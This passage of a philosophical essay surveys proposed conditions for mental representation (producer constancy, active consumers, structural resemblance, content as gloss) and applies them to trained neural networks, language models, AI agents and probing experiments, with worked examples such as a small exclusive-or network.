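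Hutto replied in the comments that he and Myin had deliberately chosen a modest standard, by which anything with "conditions of satisfaction" has content, whether or not those conditions resemble the truth conditions of a sentence. He added that if some forms of cognition had no content even in this sense, that would substantially change cognitive science, not just its vocabulary.

That is a good answer to the charge that they were demanding something like language. But the modest standard makes their conclusion harder to defend, because Millikan's theory does supply conditions of satisfaction. The frog's signal is satisfied when there is food at the right place and time. Another commenter on the post made a similar point for Dretske, who never said that content was mere correlation. For Dretske, a state gets its content when learning gives it control over behaviour *because* of what it correlates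 with, so the content doesn't have to exist beforehand. Hutto and Myin can insist that conditions of this kind aren't really conditions of correctness. It is hard to say what would settle that, and Piccinini's suspicion that the dispute is about words seems more justified here.

Several philosophers, including Clark and Michael Wheeler, had proposed that actions involve "minimal" representations, pared down to suit fast, practical activity. Shaun Gallagher's earlier paper, *Are minimal representations still representations?* (2008), argued that such notions don't apply to action, and that self-organising dynamical systems offer a better account of it. He held that sceptics could make this case without attacking representation in general. According to Wheeler (2008), in *Minimal Representing*, Gallagher's complaint was that the paring down removes everything that made the states representations,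 such as being discrete, lasting, or able to work without their targets. Wheeler replied that some minimal representations do last. Maja Matarić's robot Toto, for example, recorded a wall on its right as a pattern of sonar and compass readings, and stored it for finding its way later.

### Constancy in the producer

People who accept that existing definitions are too permissive, but want to keep representations, have mostly tried to add a condition. One proposed condition concerns how the producer makes the state. Kim Sterelny, Tyler Burge and Peter Schulte have all defended versions of it.

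These critics want to exclude the hormone vasopressin. When the blood becomes too concentrated, a region at the base of the brain releases vasopressin, which makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. The process has a producer and a consumer that evolved together, and the hormone's function is to adapt the kidneys' activity to the state of the blood. If the blood counts as part of the kidneys' environment, vasopressin meets Chemero's definition. But one can explain all of this by saying that concentrated blood causes the release of vasopressin. Saying that the hormone "represents" high concentration adds nothing, as long as it is clear that the process has a biological function and doesn't happen by luck.

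Schulte requires, roughly, that a representation's producer respond to a range of different stimuli, each of which indicates the same thing in the world. The visual system of the piping plover, a shorebird that lures predators away from its nest with a display, meets this condition. A fox produces a different image on the plover's retina from every angle and distance, and in every kind of light, but the bird's visual system can go into the same state in response to all of these images. Psychologists call this ability *perceptual constancy*. In a simplified account of vasopressin, only one kind of stimulus triggers its release, so vasopressin doesn't qualify as a representation.

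The condition also explains why it is useful to mention the predator. If we explained the display by the exact pattern of light on the retina, we would miss that the bird would have done the same thing had the fox been further to the left. Mentioning a more distant cause adds nothing like this for a firing pin, because there is only one way to set it off. This seems a good reply to Ramsey's argument about relays. The condition also helps explain why the bird's internal state is about the fox and not the image on the retina, when both are among its causes. If many different images can produce the state, the fox is the obvious thing they have in common.

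But the condition may be too strict. Honeybees that smell a familiar flower in the hive will fly out to a place where they have found that flower before. The bee presumably detects the scent in only one way, when a particular mixture of chemicals reaches its antennae. Yet it combines the scent with a memory of where the flowers are, and rewards can change what it does next. This looks more like representation than vasopressin does because of what happens after the bee detects the scent.

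### A consumer that can act on its own

The philosopher Patrick Butlin therefore looks for the missing condition in the consumer. His first example is a flintlock pistol, in which pulling the trigger makes a flint strike steel, and the spark sets off the powder. The spark has a producer and a consumer, but nobody would say that it represents the pull of the trigger to the powder, which just explodes. By contrast, an ant that detects its nestmates' alarm chemical and rushes towards the source is doing something it could also have done for other reasons.

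This contrast is hard to turn into a definition. It isn't enough to require that the consumer be able to respond to the state in more than one way, as Butlin shows with silk trees, which fold their leaves at night. A chemical closes the leaf by changing the size of cells in the joint at its base. If the tree could also make a second chemical that blocked the first, the joint would sometimes close and sometimes stay open when the first was present, but it would be no more active a consumer than before. Nor is it enough to require that something else be able to cause the same behaviour, because vasopressin wouldn't become a representation if a second organ released a hormone like it.

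Butlin proposes that the smallest mechanism whose function includes responding to the state must be separate from the smallest mechanism that can generate the resulting behaviour, meaning that neither is part of the other. In the silk tree, the chemical doesn't qualify because it acts on channels in the cells of the joint that moves the leaf, so the channels are part of the mechanism that generates the movement. In the ant, the mechanism that detects the alarm is separate from the machinery for running, which works whether or not there is an alarm.

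The separation matters because we then have to explain both how the ant runs and how it comes to run at the right time. Only the second explanation needs to mention the alarm, and there it helps to say that the chemical represents danger. With vasopressin there is only one process to explain. Butlin's condition thus answers the complaint that calling something a representation merely repeats the causal explanation in other words.

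It is less clear how to apply the condition inside a brain, because the condition doesn't specify which behaviour is relevant. Activity in the human orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, seems to represent how rewarding various outcomes would be. Other areas use this activity to work out the best action, which the person then carries out. If the relevant behaviour is the person's action, the mechanisms for choosing it and carrying it out are plausibly separate, so the activity qualifies. If the relevant behaviour is the next step in the calculation, it is doubtful that there are two mechanisms.

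### Maps and models

Ramsey takes maps as his model of what a representation should be. Peirce distinguished signs that resemble what they stand for, such as maps, from signs that causally depend on what they stand for, such as tree rings. Receptors are like tree rings, and Ramsey doubts that anything can work as a sign of that kind without someone to interpret it, whereas a mechanism can use a map without understanding it.

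The resemblance needn't be visible. Morgan quotes the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 suggested that organisms carry small-scale models of the world in their heads. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine made of pulleys and levers, which looks nothing like a tide but works in the same way in certain respects. Mathematically, the least one can ask for is a *homomorphism*. This is a function φ that takes each part of the model to a part of the target and preserves some relation. For any two parts a and b of the model,

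if a R b, then φ(a) S φ(b)

On a street map, R might be "is to the left of" and S "is to the west of". Unlike an isomorphism, a homomorphism can match two parts of the model to the same part of the target and can leave some of the target out, so it allows incomplete maps.

Since such matches are easy to find, resemblance alone is not enough. The psychologist Randy Gallistel also requires that causal connections keep the model matched to its target, and that the model guide behaviour towards the target. But the governor can meet these requirements too, because wider arm angles go with faster speeds, the spindle keeps the angle matched to the speed, and the angle controls the valve. Morgan argues that this is no accident. He thinks that once we spell out the receptor and map-like notions properly, anything that satisfies one also satisfies the other. In his view, they seem different only because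 people who talk about inner maps are tacitly thinking of the mental models we use in memory and imagination.

Under Gładziejewski's stricter test, a state counts as a representation if it structurally resembles its target, the resemblance guides action, the state can be decoupled from the target, and the system can detect the state's errors. He presents these conditions as jointly sufficient, not as a definition, because anything that meets all four is enough like a familiar representation to deserve the name. Philosophers call such states structural representations, or *S-representations*.

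The last two conditions exclude a counterexample to Ramsey's version. Ramsey describes a toy car that gets through an S-shaped tunnel because a rudder follows a groove of the same shape and turns the wheels. He counts the groove as a representation of the tunnel. Tonneau objected that, by the same measure, a key represents a lock. A key works because its structure resembles the lock's, but it does nothing away from the lock and can't detect that it doesn't fit. The groove is excluded too, because a car that hits the wall can't detect that the groove was wrong.

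The standard example of an S-representation is a rat's cognitive map. *Place cells* in the rat's hippocampus fire when it is in particular places. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (Lee and Calder 2023) describes how such a map would meet the four conditions. The firing rates of the cells and the strengths of the connections between them correspond to distances in the rat's surroundings. The rat exploits this correspondence to get around and can use the map offline to plan a route. If the map leads the rat astray, the rat can correct the map. The map meets Ramsey's demand that what a state is about be relevant to what it does, because a rat with a more accurate map is more likely to reach its destination.

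The silk tree illustrates Morgan's other objection, that plants have structural representations too. Its leaf movements follow a circadian clock, whose successive states correspond to successive times of day. Such clocks control what a plant does, can run for a while without daylight, and adjust when the time of dawn changes. On a generous reading, that last ability could count as error detection. So Gładziejewski's extra conditions may not exclude plants.

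It isn't obvious that defenders of structural representations have to answer Morgan's objection, since Morgan denies only that these representations are distinctively mental. Lee and Calder claim only to describe one kind of representation, without assuming that representations are what make a process cognitive. A defender can therefore accept that a silk tree represents the time of day. The objection is a bigger problem for anyone who hoped that finding a map inside a system would show that it has something like a mind.

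### Content as a gloss

Structural resemblance doesn't determine what a map represents, since the same structure may match many things. Ramsey answers that what the map represents depends on what is being explained. If a theory is about how a rat gets home, the map in the rat's head represents the rat's surroundings. Morgan finds this puzzling because it seems to imply that rats' maps had no definite content until scientists studied them.

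Egan accepts something close to this and builds a theory on it. Her simplest example is a machine that adds. Describing it as an adder takes two mappings. The first, which she calls f_R, groups the machine's physical states p into the types s that matter to how it works. The second, f_I, assigns a number to each type. The machine adds if, whenever it is in states that the two mappings take to n and m, it goes into a state that they take to n + m:

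f_I(f_R(p₃)) = f_I(f_R(p₁)) + f_I(f_R(p₂))

If the first two states stand for 2 and 3, the third must stand for 5. The states that f_R picks out are the vehicles, and Egan thinks they are as real as genes. When a theory is about something like vision, she places the contents that f_I assigns outside the theory proper, which consists of the mathematical function the system computes, how it computes it, and facts about what its states normally correlate with. Egan argues that this is enough to explain why the organism succeeds and why it sometimes fails. Saying that a state represents an edge or a fly is an *intentional gloss*, which connects the theory to the ability we set out to understand.

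Supporters of Millikan's approach have never agreed on whether the frog's signal represents a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing. Egan thinks the answer depends on what one is explaining. *Fly* suits explaining the frog's place in its environment, while *small dark thing* may suit explaining how its visual system works. If a theorist chooses *fly*, a signal caused by a pellet is a misrepresentation.

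A theorist can't assign a content to a brain state just because it is possible on paper. To interpret some brain states as representing the prices in a stock market index, one would have to show that the states followed the market. The gloss also gives Egan an answer to Hutto and Myin. They thought that anyone facing the hard problem of content had to give up content, hope for another scientific basis for it, or treat it as a basic feature of the world. She proposes to keep content, but outside the theory proper, where it doesn't need that kind of basis.

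Egan replies to Ramsey by denying that a state's content explains what it does, and so rejects the second step of his argument. She also denies that her view makes everything a representation, because it covers only theories of cognitive capacities and implies nothing about governors. But within such theories, a state is a representation rather than a causal relay only because someone has assigned it a content. Ramsey could fairly object that representation then plays no part in the explanation. Egan answers that successful explanations are like this. Biochemistry explained life without mentioning a vital force, and nobody now thinks the explanation is incomplete.

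Egan's position is therefore close to Chemero's. Both think that the best theory of a capacity could do without content, even if the system contains states that can correctly be called representations. Unlike Chemero, Egan explains why scientists still talk about content. It helps them keep track of what happens inside a complicated system, and it can stand in for a mechanism they haven't yet worked out. The vision scientist David Marr, for instance, called one structure in his theory an EDGE, which indicated the part it would play in the processing.

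The four repairs disagree most about the frog. Its retinal cells respond to a fairly simple pattern and can't perform their function when nothing is there, but the rest of the frog is flexible enough to be an active consumer. A "no" in the first three rows below means a state doesn't qualify in that way. It might still be a representation for another reason, since Butlin and Gładziejewski offer sufficient conditions.

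| Repair | Governor's arms | Frog's fly detector | Rat's place cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constancy in the producer | No. Only the turning of the spindle sets the angle. | Probably not. The cells respond to one kind of pattern on the retina. | Yes. Sights, smells and the rat's own movements can all indicate the same place. |
| Active consumer | Probably not. The linkage that responds to the arms is part of what moves the valve. | Probably, if other signals can also make the frog turn and snap. | Yes, if the behaviour is walking, which a rat can do without consulting a map. |
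| Structural resemblance, with Gładziejewski's other conditions | No. The arms can't work offline or detect errors. | No, for the same reasons. | Yes, according to Lee and Calder. |
| Content as a gloss | No verdict, since controlling an engine isn't a cognitive capacity. | Yes, but the content depends on what the theorist is explaining. | Yes. Places are the natural content in a theory of navigation. |

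## Applying the definition to a trained neural network

Philosophers designed most of these repairs with animals and plants in mind. Neural networks are easier to examine, because anyone with a network's weights can read every hidden state exactly, change it, and rerun the network. Their history is also easier to recover, since developers choose the training data and the loss.

### A network small enough to check by hand

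Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A staircase lamp with a switch at each end can work this way, lighting up when exactly one switch is up. A network with three hidden units can compute it:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₃ = x₁

output = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0·h₃

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
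| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The unit h₃ copies the first input, x₁. If all four input combinations are equally common, h₃ carries one bit of information about x₁, while h₁ carries only half a bit. But h₃ fails the use criterion because the network multiplies it by zero when computing the output, so setting h₃ to 1 or to 1,000 does not change the output.

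The other two units pass. On the input (1,1), h₂ is 1 and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. Forcing h₂ to 0 changes the output to 2. On the input (1,0), forcing h₁ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. h₂ carries no information that h₁ lacks, because h₂ is 1 exactly when h₁ is 2. The network still needs h₂ because the output is a weighted sum of h₁ and h₂ plus a constant, and no multiple of h₁ plus a constant gives 0, 1 and 0 when h₁ is 0, 1 and 2.

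The content of h₂ is much less clear. It could mean "both inputs are on", "the sum is above one", or the instruction "subtract two". The first two readings agree on all four inputs and differ only on inputs that the network was never meant to receive. On (1.5, 0), for example, h₂ is 0.5, which is wrong if it means "both inputs are on" and correct if it means "the sum is above one". Forcing h₂ to different values shows how much the output depends on it, but the results fit all three readings equally well.

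R2 also requires some aspect of the environment for the state to suit. Considered only as arithmetic, the network has no environment, so h₂ can't be wrong about anything. If the network is connected to the staircase and the sensor on the lower switch sticks at 1, then h₂ is 1 and the lamp stays dark when only the upper switch is up. It is natural to say that h₂ then misrepresents the switches, although the weights have not changed.

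### Layers that train together

R1 requires a producer and a consumer that have come to fit one another. In a language model, the earlier layers produce a hidden state and the later layers consume it. Training adjusts all these layers together using backpropagation, an algorithm that computes the effect of every weight on the loss at once (*The New Associationism*, 2026).

A single hidden unit is enough to show why this makes the layers fit. Let h = wx be the unit's activation, o = vh the output, t the right answer, and L = ½(o − t)² the loss. Then

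∂L/∂w = (o − t)·v·x

∂L/∂v = (o − t)·h

Training adapts the producer to how the consumer currently uses its state, and adapts the consumer to the producer in turn. The change in the producer's weight w depends on the consumer's weight v, and the change in v depends on the activation h that the producer supplies. For example, when x = 1, w = 0.5 and t = 3, training raises w if v is 2 and lowers it if v is −2.

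So a trained network seems to meet R1 about as clearly as the frog's retina and tongue do. R1 excludes h₃ because, while its outgoing weight v is zero, ∂L/∂w is also zero, and training doesn't change the weights that produce h₃. R1 also excludes a researcher's probe, a small model trained to read some property off the hidden states, because the network is never adjusted to suit the probe that is fitted to it. But R1 will exclude very few of the states that later layers do use.

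### Training as a source of function

Philosophers who tie content to function don't usually require the function to come from evolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually have in mind natural selection "or some other similar process". This matters for neural networks because they don't reproduce and nobody assigns functions to their hidden units. For language models, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the function of a configuration of weights depends on how it helps lower the loss during training.

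This fits Millikan's theory fairly well. Each training step makes a slightly altered copy of the weights, and the weights' effect on the loss partly explains why later copies are as they are. A hidden state lasts only while the network processes an input, but it can derive a function from the weights that produce it, much as a bee's dance derives one from the mechanisms that produce the dance. Training is also more selective than evolution in one respect. *The New Associationism* stresses that a network gets a score on each example, whereas natural selection acts on the combined results of an animal's life.

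*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a conference talk, questions whether training is genuine learning, or at least the kind that can give a state the function of representing. It suggests that existing theories may need important changes before they apply to networks, or that networks may need a different theory. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes language models as the first systems this sophisticated to arise without anything like perception, development or evolution.

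Accidental doubles are also a problem for a theory based on history. Suppose a random number generator happens to produce the weights of the exclusive-or network. By Millikan's standard, h₂ would have no function in this network, though it would work exactly as it does in the trained one. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which applies ideas from theories like Millikan's to AI systems, lists this among the standard objections to such theories. Landau and Keren think Shea's version makes the problem less serious. For Shea, an accidental double has no settled content at first but can acquire some as it learns from feedback. A network that is never trained again could not acquire content this way.

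*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), another conference talk, therefore proposes to define functions without reference to history. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, whatever its training rewarded. A component gets a function by contributing to the function of the whole, even if engineers don't know what the component does. The talk compares networks to Roman concrete, which resists seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that are hard to fracture. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function because it helped the concrete serve the Romans' purpose.

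These "deployment functions" allow for malfunction and misrepresentation. Chemero's definition seems to permit deployment functions, since the 2009 version requires a function without specifying where it comes from. They also suit researchers who want to know why a model fails at its present job. But they make a state's content depend on how each customer uses the network. Two copies of one network could represent different things because one company uses it to answer geography questions and another to write fantasy novels. That isn't absurd for an artefact, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped to find a state's content by studying only the network and its training.

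### Horses, and cows at night

If training can give a state a function, it might also determine what the state represents when correlation can't. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about interpreting the internals of neural networks, applies the disjunction problem to these networks. In its example, someone sees a cow through a window at night and takes it for a horse. If the state in their head means "horse, or cow at night", they haven't made a mistake.

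Measuring information more carefully makes this worse. Suppose an image network is given 1,000 pictures, of which 500 show horses, 50 show cows at night and 450 show other things. One hidden unit is active for all the horses and night cows, and for nothing else. Its activity carries about 0.76 bits of information about whether the picture shows a horse, and about 0.99 bits about whether it shows a horse or a cow at night. A researcher who labels units by whatever they carry most information about would therefore label this one "horse or cow at night", and under that label the unit is never wrong.

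The dialogue's proposed solution is to look at what training optimised the unit for, as well as what the unit does. If training was shaping the unit to respond to horses, then a response to a cow is an error, even if training never removed it. One of the two speakers isn't sure this is the right approach, but says it at least allows for error.

Suppose a unit in the network responds to horses but also to cows at night. Whether it counts as an imperfect horse detector depends on the training data. If the training pictures included night cows labelled "cow", the loss went up each time the unit's activity led to the answer "horse" for one of them, and training pushed against that response. In that case, it seems fair to call the unit an imperfect horse detector. But if the labellers also mistook the night cows for horses, training rewarded the response.

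A commenter on the dialogue raised the harder case, in which the unit never encountered a cow at night and nothing selected against responding to one. Its response to tonight's cow is then a side effect of its past successes, but so is its response to a horse it has never seen. A follower of Millikan could correctly reply that horses explain those successes and night cows don't, but horse-shaped outlines also explain them, and a cow at night has one. The exclusive-or network has the same problem. If it trains only on 0s and 1s, "both inputs are on" and "the sum is above one" explain its success equally well, so we can't use its history to choose between them.

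The same commenter suggested using future selection instead. If mistaking the cow would get the response corrected later, the response is a malfunction now. But developers often stop training a network before they release it. Such a network would never be corrected, so by this test, oddly, nothing in it could malfunction.

A more promising suggestion in the comments was to look at predictions. Someone who takes the cow for a horse expects to see a horse when they switch on a torch. If they instead thought a brown coat and black and white patches were equally likely, "horse, or cow at night" would accurately describe their state. Researchers could apply this to a network by checking what its later layers do with the state. The commenter rejected explanations in terms of purpose, but the suggestion is close to Millikan's advice to look at the consumer, and it doesn't require knowing the network's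 history.

Another objection is that training scores the output of the whole network, so it needn't make any individual unit stand for anything in particular. Suppose one unit responds to horses and submarines, and another to horses and tarantulas' legs. A later layer that outputs "horse" only when both are active would do very well, although at best only the pair represents horses, not either unit alone. We might then learn the pair's function from the training history, but only after working out that the two units should be interpreted together.

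### Poland, or sentences about Poland

Language models raise the question of content in a more general form, because many of them were trained only on text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) recounts a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. A brilliant octopus taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually answers one of the islanders in the other's place. Bender and Koller think the octopus has no way to connect the word "coconut" to actual coconuts, because it has never come across one.

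Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière disagree. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026; first posted as a preprint in 2023), they argue that a model's states can be about the world if they carry information about it and a history of selection has given them the function of doing so. In a post about the paper on the Brains blog, they explain that text can supply this information because people who live in the world wrote it. This link to the world is indirect, but so are many of ours. In the preprint, they point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they have heard or read about it.

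Indirect links are too common to show much on their own. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that appeals to history can make reference seem to require too little, as if a link from a word through the training data to an object were enough. The argument therefore depends mostly on what training selected for.

In *pre-training*, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the word that came next. If the text reads "the capital of Poland is Warsaw" and the model gave "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11, whether or not Warsaw is the capital. Developers then usually *fine-tune* the model. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its scores serve as rewards for the language model.

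Williams illustrates the difference by imagining that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, but fails if its task is to name the capital. Williams thinks pre-training sets the first task and fine-tuning can set the second, because raters reward answers partly for being true. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise expresses doubt that pre-training alone gives a model a function that involves the world.

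Hidden states may still have such a function in a model that only predicts text. Suppose the text so far suggests a writer who is bad at geography. The model might work out a country's real capital as an intermediate step, then predict the wrong city the writer would name. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point, more tentatively, about models trained to predict legal moves in board games. Tracking the board helps the model predict these moves, so training may select for states that track it.

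*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* objects that hidden states in a pre-trained model represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. This is plausible when human beliefs differ from the facts. If every rater thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, fine-tuning would reward "Sydney". But a schoolteacher with the same belief would reward that answer too, and we don't usually conclude that the pupils' thoughts are about the teacher's beliefs rather than about Australia.

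Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, thinks that cases like the pupils' are different because a child is already in touch with the world before learning any words. The world shaped the frog directly, because a frog that got things wrong went hungry. A language model only has to satisfy raters who are in touch with the world, so its connection to the world comes through them. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. The settlers' use of words changes quickly, since "outside" now means a deadly near-vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on what they write.

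The Mars example shows that the model's states can go out of date, not that they are about text. A map of a town that has burned down is still a map of that town, though it is now wrong. On Williams's view, if the raters rewarded good advice, the suggestion to go outside is an error about the settlers' surroundings. Cojocariu has a stronger case about what did the selecting, because that process had contact with the world only through people's judgements.

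Some training no longer works that way. Developers reward models for writing programs that pass automatic tests, and whether a program runs doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which train on images, language, and records of the robot's position and movements. At least some of these models' states survive training because they help select actions that bring about a particular result in the world. The charge of borrowing is much weaker against these systems. Cojocariu would probably still reject them, because he thinks a connection to the world must develop from a series of encounters that matter to the one who has them.

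Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* treats a language model as a model in the scientific sense and concludes that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that its makers construct. That may well be right about the model as a whole, but its individual hidden states could still represent other things, just as a novel about a fictional town can contain a sentence about the real Paris.

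### Do the variants matter?

R3 requires a family of related states that correspond to related conditions. In the exclusive-or network, h₁ is the best example, because its values of 0, 1 and 2 match the number of switches that are up. Hidden states in language models often seem to vary in this way. Williams describes work in which researchers gave models the names of colours and compared the resulting hidden states with a standard chart of how colours look. Similar colours tended to produce similar states, though the match was modest.

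This match doesn't satisfy R3 by itself, because the variants also need the *function* of adapting the consumer to matching variants of the target. In an example Williams borrows from Shea, brain cells differ slightly in hue, and their hues might happen to match some pattern in a person's surroundings. No process in the brain responds to a cell's hue, so the hues don't represent anything. The same could be true of distances between hidden states, unless later layers are sensitive to them.

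Even if later layers are sensitive to the distances, the match with real colours could be a side effect. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar contexts, partly because the colours are similar, so a hidden state that corresponds to how people use the words will also correspond to the colours. Williams thinks we have to find out which correspondence explains the model's success, and the best evidence would come from cases where the two differ. For example, writers may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with its capital, Abuja. Researchers could change a model's hidden states to match either the real capitals or the patterns in the text more closely, and see which change improves its answers.

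What counts as an improvement depends on R2. Williams would score a pre-trained model by how probable its answers are, and a fine-tuned model by whether its answers are true. Settling R3 for a language model therefore requires first deciding what its states are for.

### Chemero on language models

Chemero's argument about language models doesn't depend on these clauses. In *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*, a short comment in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Chemero (2023) calls the models impressive but says they can't replace all scientific theories of cognition. He thinks a science of cognition has to study people as social animals with bodies, who live among other people, tools and institutions.

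In the University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023), Chemero grants that language models are intelligent in the everyday sense of the word, but says they need far more training than a person does, often make things up, and don't know what their sentences mean. He says they build sentences by repeatedly adding the most likely next word and don't care whether the result is true. In his view, language models "don't give a damn", whereas people care about the world because they are living beings committed to their own survival.

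None of this implies that a model's hidden states fail R1, R2 or R3. A steam-engine governor meets Chemero's definition even though it doesn't care about anything. His remark about the most likely next word describes pre-training better than fine-tuning, but a model trained to be accurate still has nothing to lose by being wrong. Whether hidden states count as representations hardly matters to his argument, which is about how models differ from people.

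Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept most of Chemero's argument. They say that a system can have states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. They differ from him in emphasis, since they hold that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for content. In the 2023 version of their paper, they imagine a model trained on complete recordings of what people see, hear and feel, and of how they move. Such a model would capture a great deal about how sights go with sounds and movements, but it would still only be predicting the next part of a recording. Chemero has no reason to object to this example, because a model trained on recordings of bodily life still wouldn't have a body.

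*The body in language, the language beyond the body* also denies that the models' success refutes the claim that human language depends on bodies. How a child comes to use language is a separate question from how a model does. The paper even describes the lack of a body as a partial advantage, because models can learn from huge amounts of data much faster than anyone could learn by acting.

### What AI agents would pass

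An AI agent today is usually a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and feeds the results back to it. Suppose an agent is fixing a bug. It runs a test, reads that the test failed, edits a file and runs the test again. Suppose also that a hidden state in the model becomes active when the test fails, and that later layers use this state to choose the next command.

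This state could meet Schulte's requirement of constancy in the producer. An error message, a long technical report and a colleague's complaint can all indicate that the code is broken, and the model would need to enter the same state in response to each.

Agents also meet Butlin's requirement of an active consumer better than chatbots do. An agent's later layers respond to the state, but the command line makes the edit, and it would make the same edit if a person typed the command. So the mechanism that responds to the state is plausibly separate from the one that generates the behaviour. In a chatbot, the behaviour is the next word, and the same layers respond to the state and generate that word. But an agent's command is also made of words, so this difference depends on whether we count the command or the edit as the agent's behaviour. Butlin's examples from the brain also depend on what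 we count as the behaviour.

This kind of independence is much weaker than autonomy. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) considers both language models and the extensions that make them agent-like, and concludes that a language model isn't an autonomous agent by the standards of embodied theories of mind. One reason is that it isn't the product of its own activity, as a living thing is. An agent could meet Butlin's requirement without being the product of its own activity, and so without being autonomous in this sense.

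Two of Gładziejewski's four conditions are also easier for agents to meet. An agent can detect some of its own errors, because the test fails again. Its states can also be decoupled from their targets, meaning that they can still guide it after contact with the target is lost. A model that has only read text never had direct contact with Poland to lose. An agent that has listed the files in a folder has had contact with the folder, and can keep planning changes to a file after someone else has deleted it. Whether a state meets the other two conditions, that it structurally resembles its target and that the resemblance guides action, has to be shown with evidence about that particular state. Egan's approach would let a theorist describe the state as representing a failed test if the theory is about a cognitive capacity, but it leaves open whether debugging by a machine is one.

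Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such a system has the content. It could be the model, a planning module, the whole program, or the loop of tool use over time. Many agents also write notes for themselves. A note that reads "all tests pass" has a producer and a consumer, guides what the agent does hours later, and becomes false if someone breaks the code in the meantime. It may be the clearest representation in the system, but it is in a text file outside the network and written in a language people invented.

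## Experiments on whether a network uses the information it carries

We can tell that h₃ goes unused in the exclusive-or network because its outgoing weight is zero. A language model has billions of weights and hardly any are exactly zero, so researchers need experiments to find out which parts of a hidden state matter. Since almost any hidden state as a whole meets the use criterion, the experiments have to test particular pieces of information in it.

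### From use to the use of information

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed a way to test for this. Harding divides a network at some layer, so that the layers below produce a hidden state h for each input and the layers above turn h into an output. Suppose Z is a property of the inputs, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The hidden states represent Z if they meet three conditions:

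- Information: the hidden states carry information about Z.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: a hidden state could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input.

Harding measures information as mutual information, as Williams and Beer did for their evolved agent, but writes it in terms of uncertainty:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the hidden state, and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

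The use criterion requires only that the output depend on the state. Harding asks whether it depends on the information the state carries about Z. To test this, researchers reduce that information, leave the rest of the state alone, and check whether the output gets worse *in an expected way*. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the probabilities instead become 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the output may be worse, but the verb still agrees with "man", so the experiment must have disturbed something else.

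Yetman offers four conditions as jointly sufficient for a state R of a system to represent a feature z, and takes no position on whether they are necessary. The conditions are that R carries information about z (*information*), the system can use that information (*exploitability*), using it enables robust behaviour related to z (*behaviour*), and R is part of the causal mechanism behind that behaviour (*role*). Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in the circumstances, as when a squirrel reaches a bird feeder from many different starting points. The role condition is close to the use criterion, and the other three narrow it.

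Harding defines representation relative to a particular task, and Yetman objects that representations defined this way explain too little. A map of Toronto should help explain every trip its owner makes across the city, not just one.

Yetman also leaves out misrepresentation. He imagines a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and gets everything else wrong. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map, so a representation's accuracy can't by itself explain success and failure. That seems right, but Harding requires only that error be possible, and this map meets that requirement because its side streets are wrong.

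Leaving the condition out also creates a problem, because a car's drive shaft then seems to count as a representation. Its rotation carries information about the engine's speed, which the axle can use. The shaft makes the wheels follow the engine's speed on many kinds of road. Yetman could reply that turning the wheels isn't behaviour *related to* engine speed in the relevant sense, but he would then have to say what that sense is.

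### Reading a property off the hidden states

The usual way to test for information is to train a probe. In an example from Yetman, we want to know whether a translation model's first hidden layer carries information about whether the input is English or French. We run the model on many labelled sentences without changing its weights, and record the hidden state for each. We then train the probe, a small separate model, to predict the label from the hidden state. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the hidden units for each possible label and turns the sums into probabilities. We then test the probe on sentences it didn't see in training.

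The probe's average loss on the new sentences gives an estimate of how much information the hidden states carry about the language. If the two languages are equally common, the initial uncertainty is one bit. If the probe always gives the right language a probability of 0.9, its loss is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. The hidden states are the probe's only input, so the uncertainty that remains given them can't be larger than this loss. They therefore carry at least about 0.85 bits. They may carry more, because a better probe might have a lower loss.

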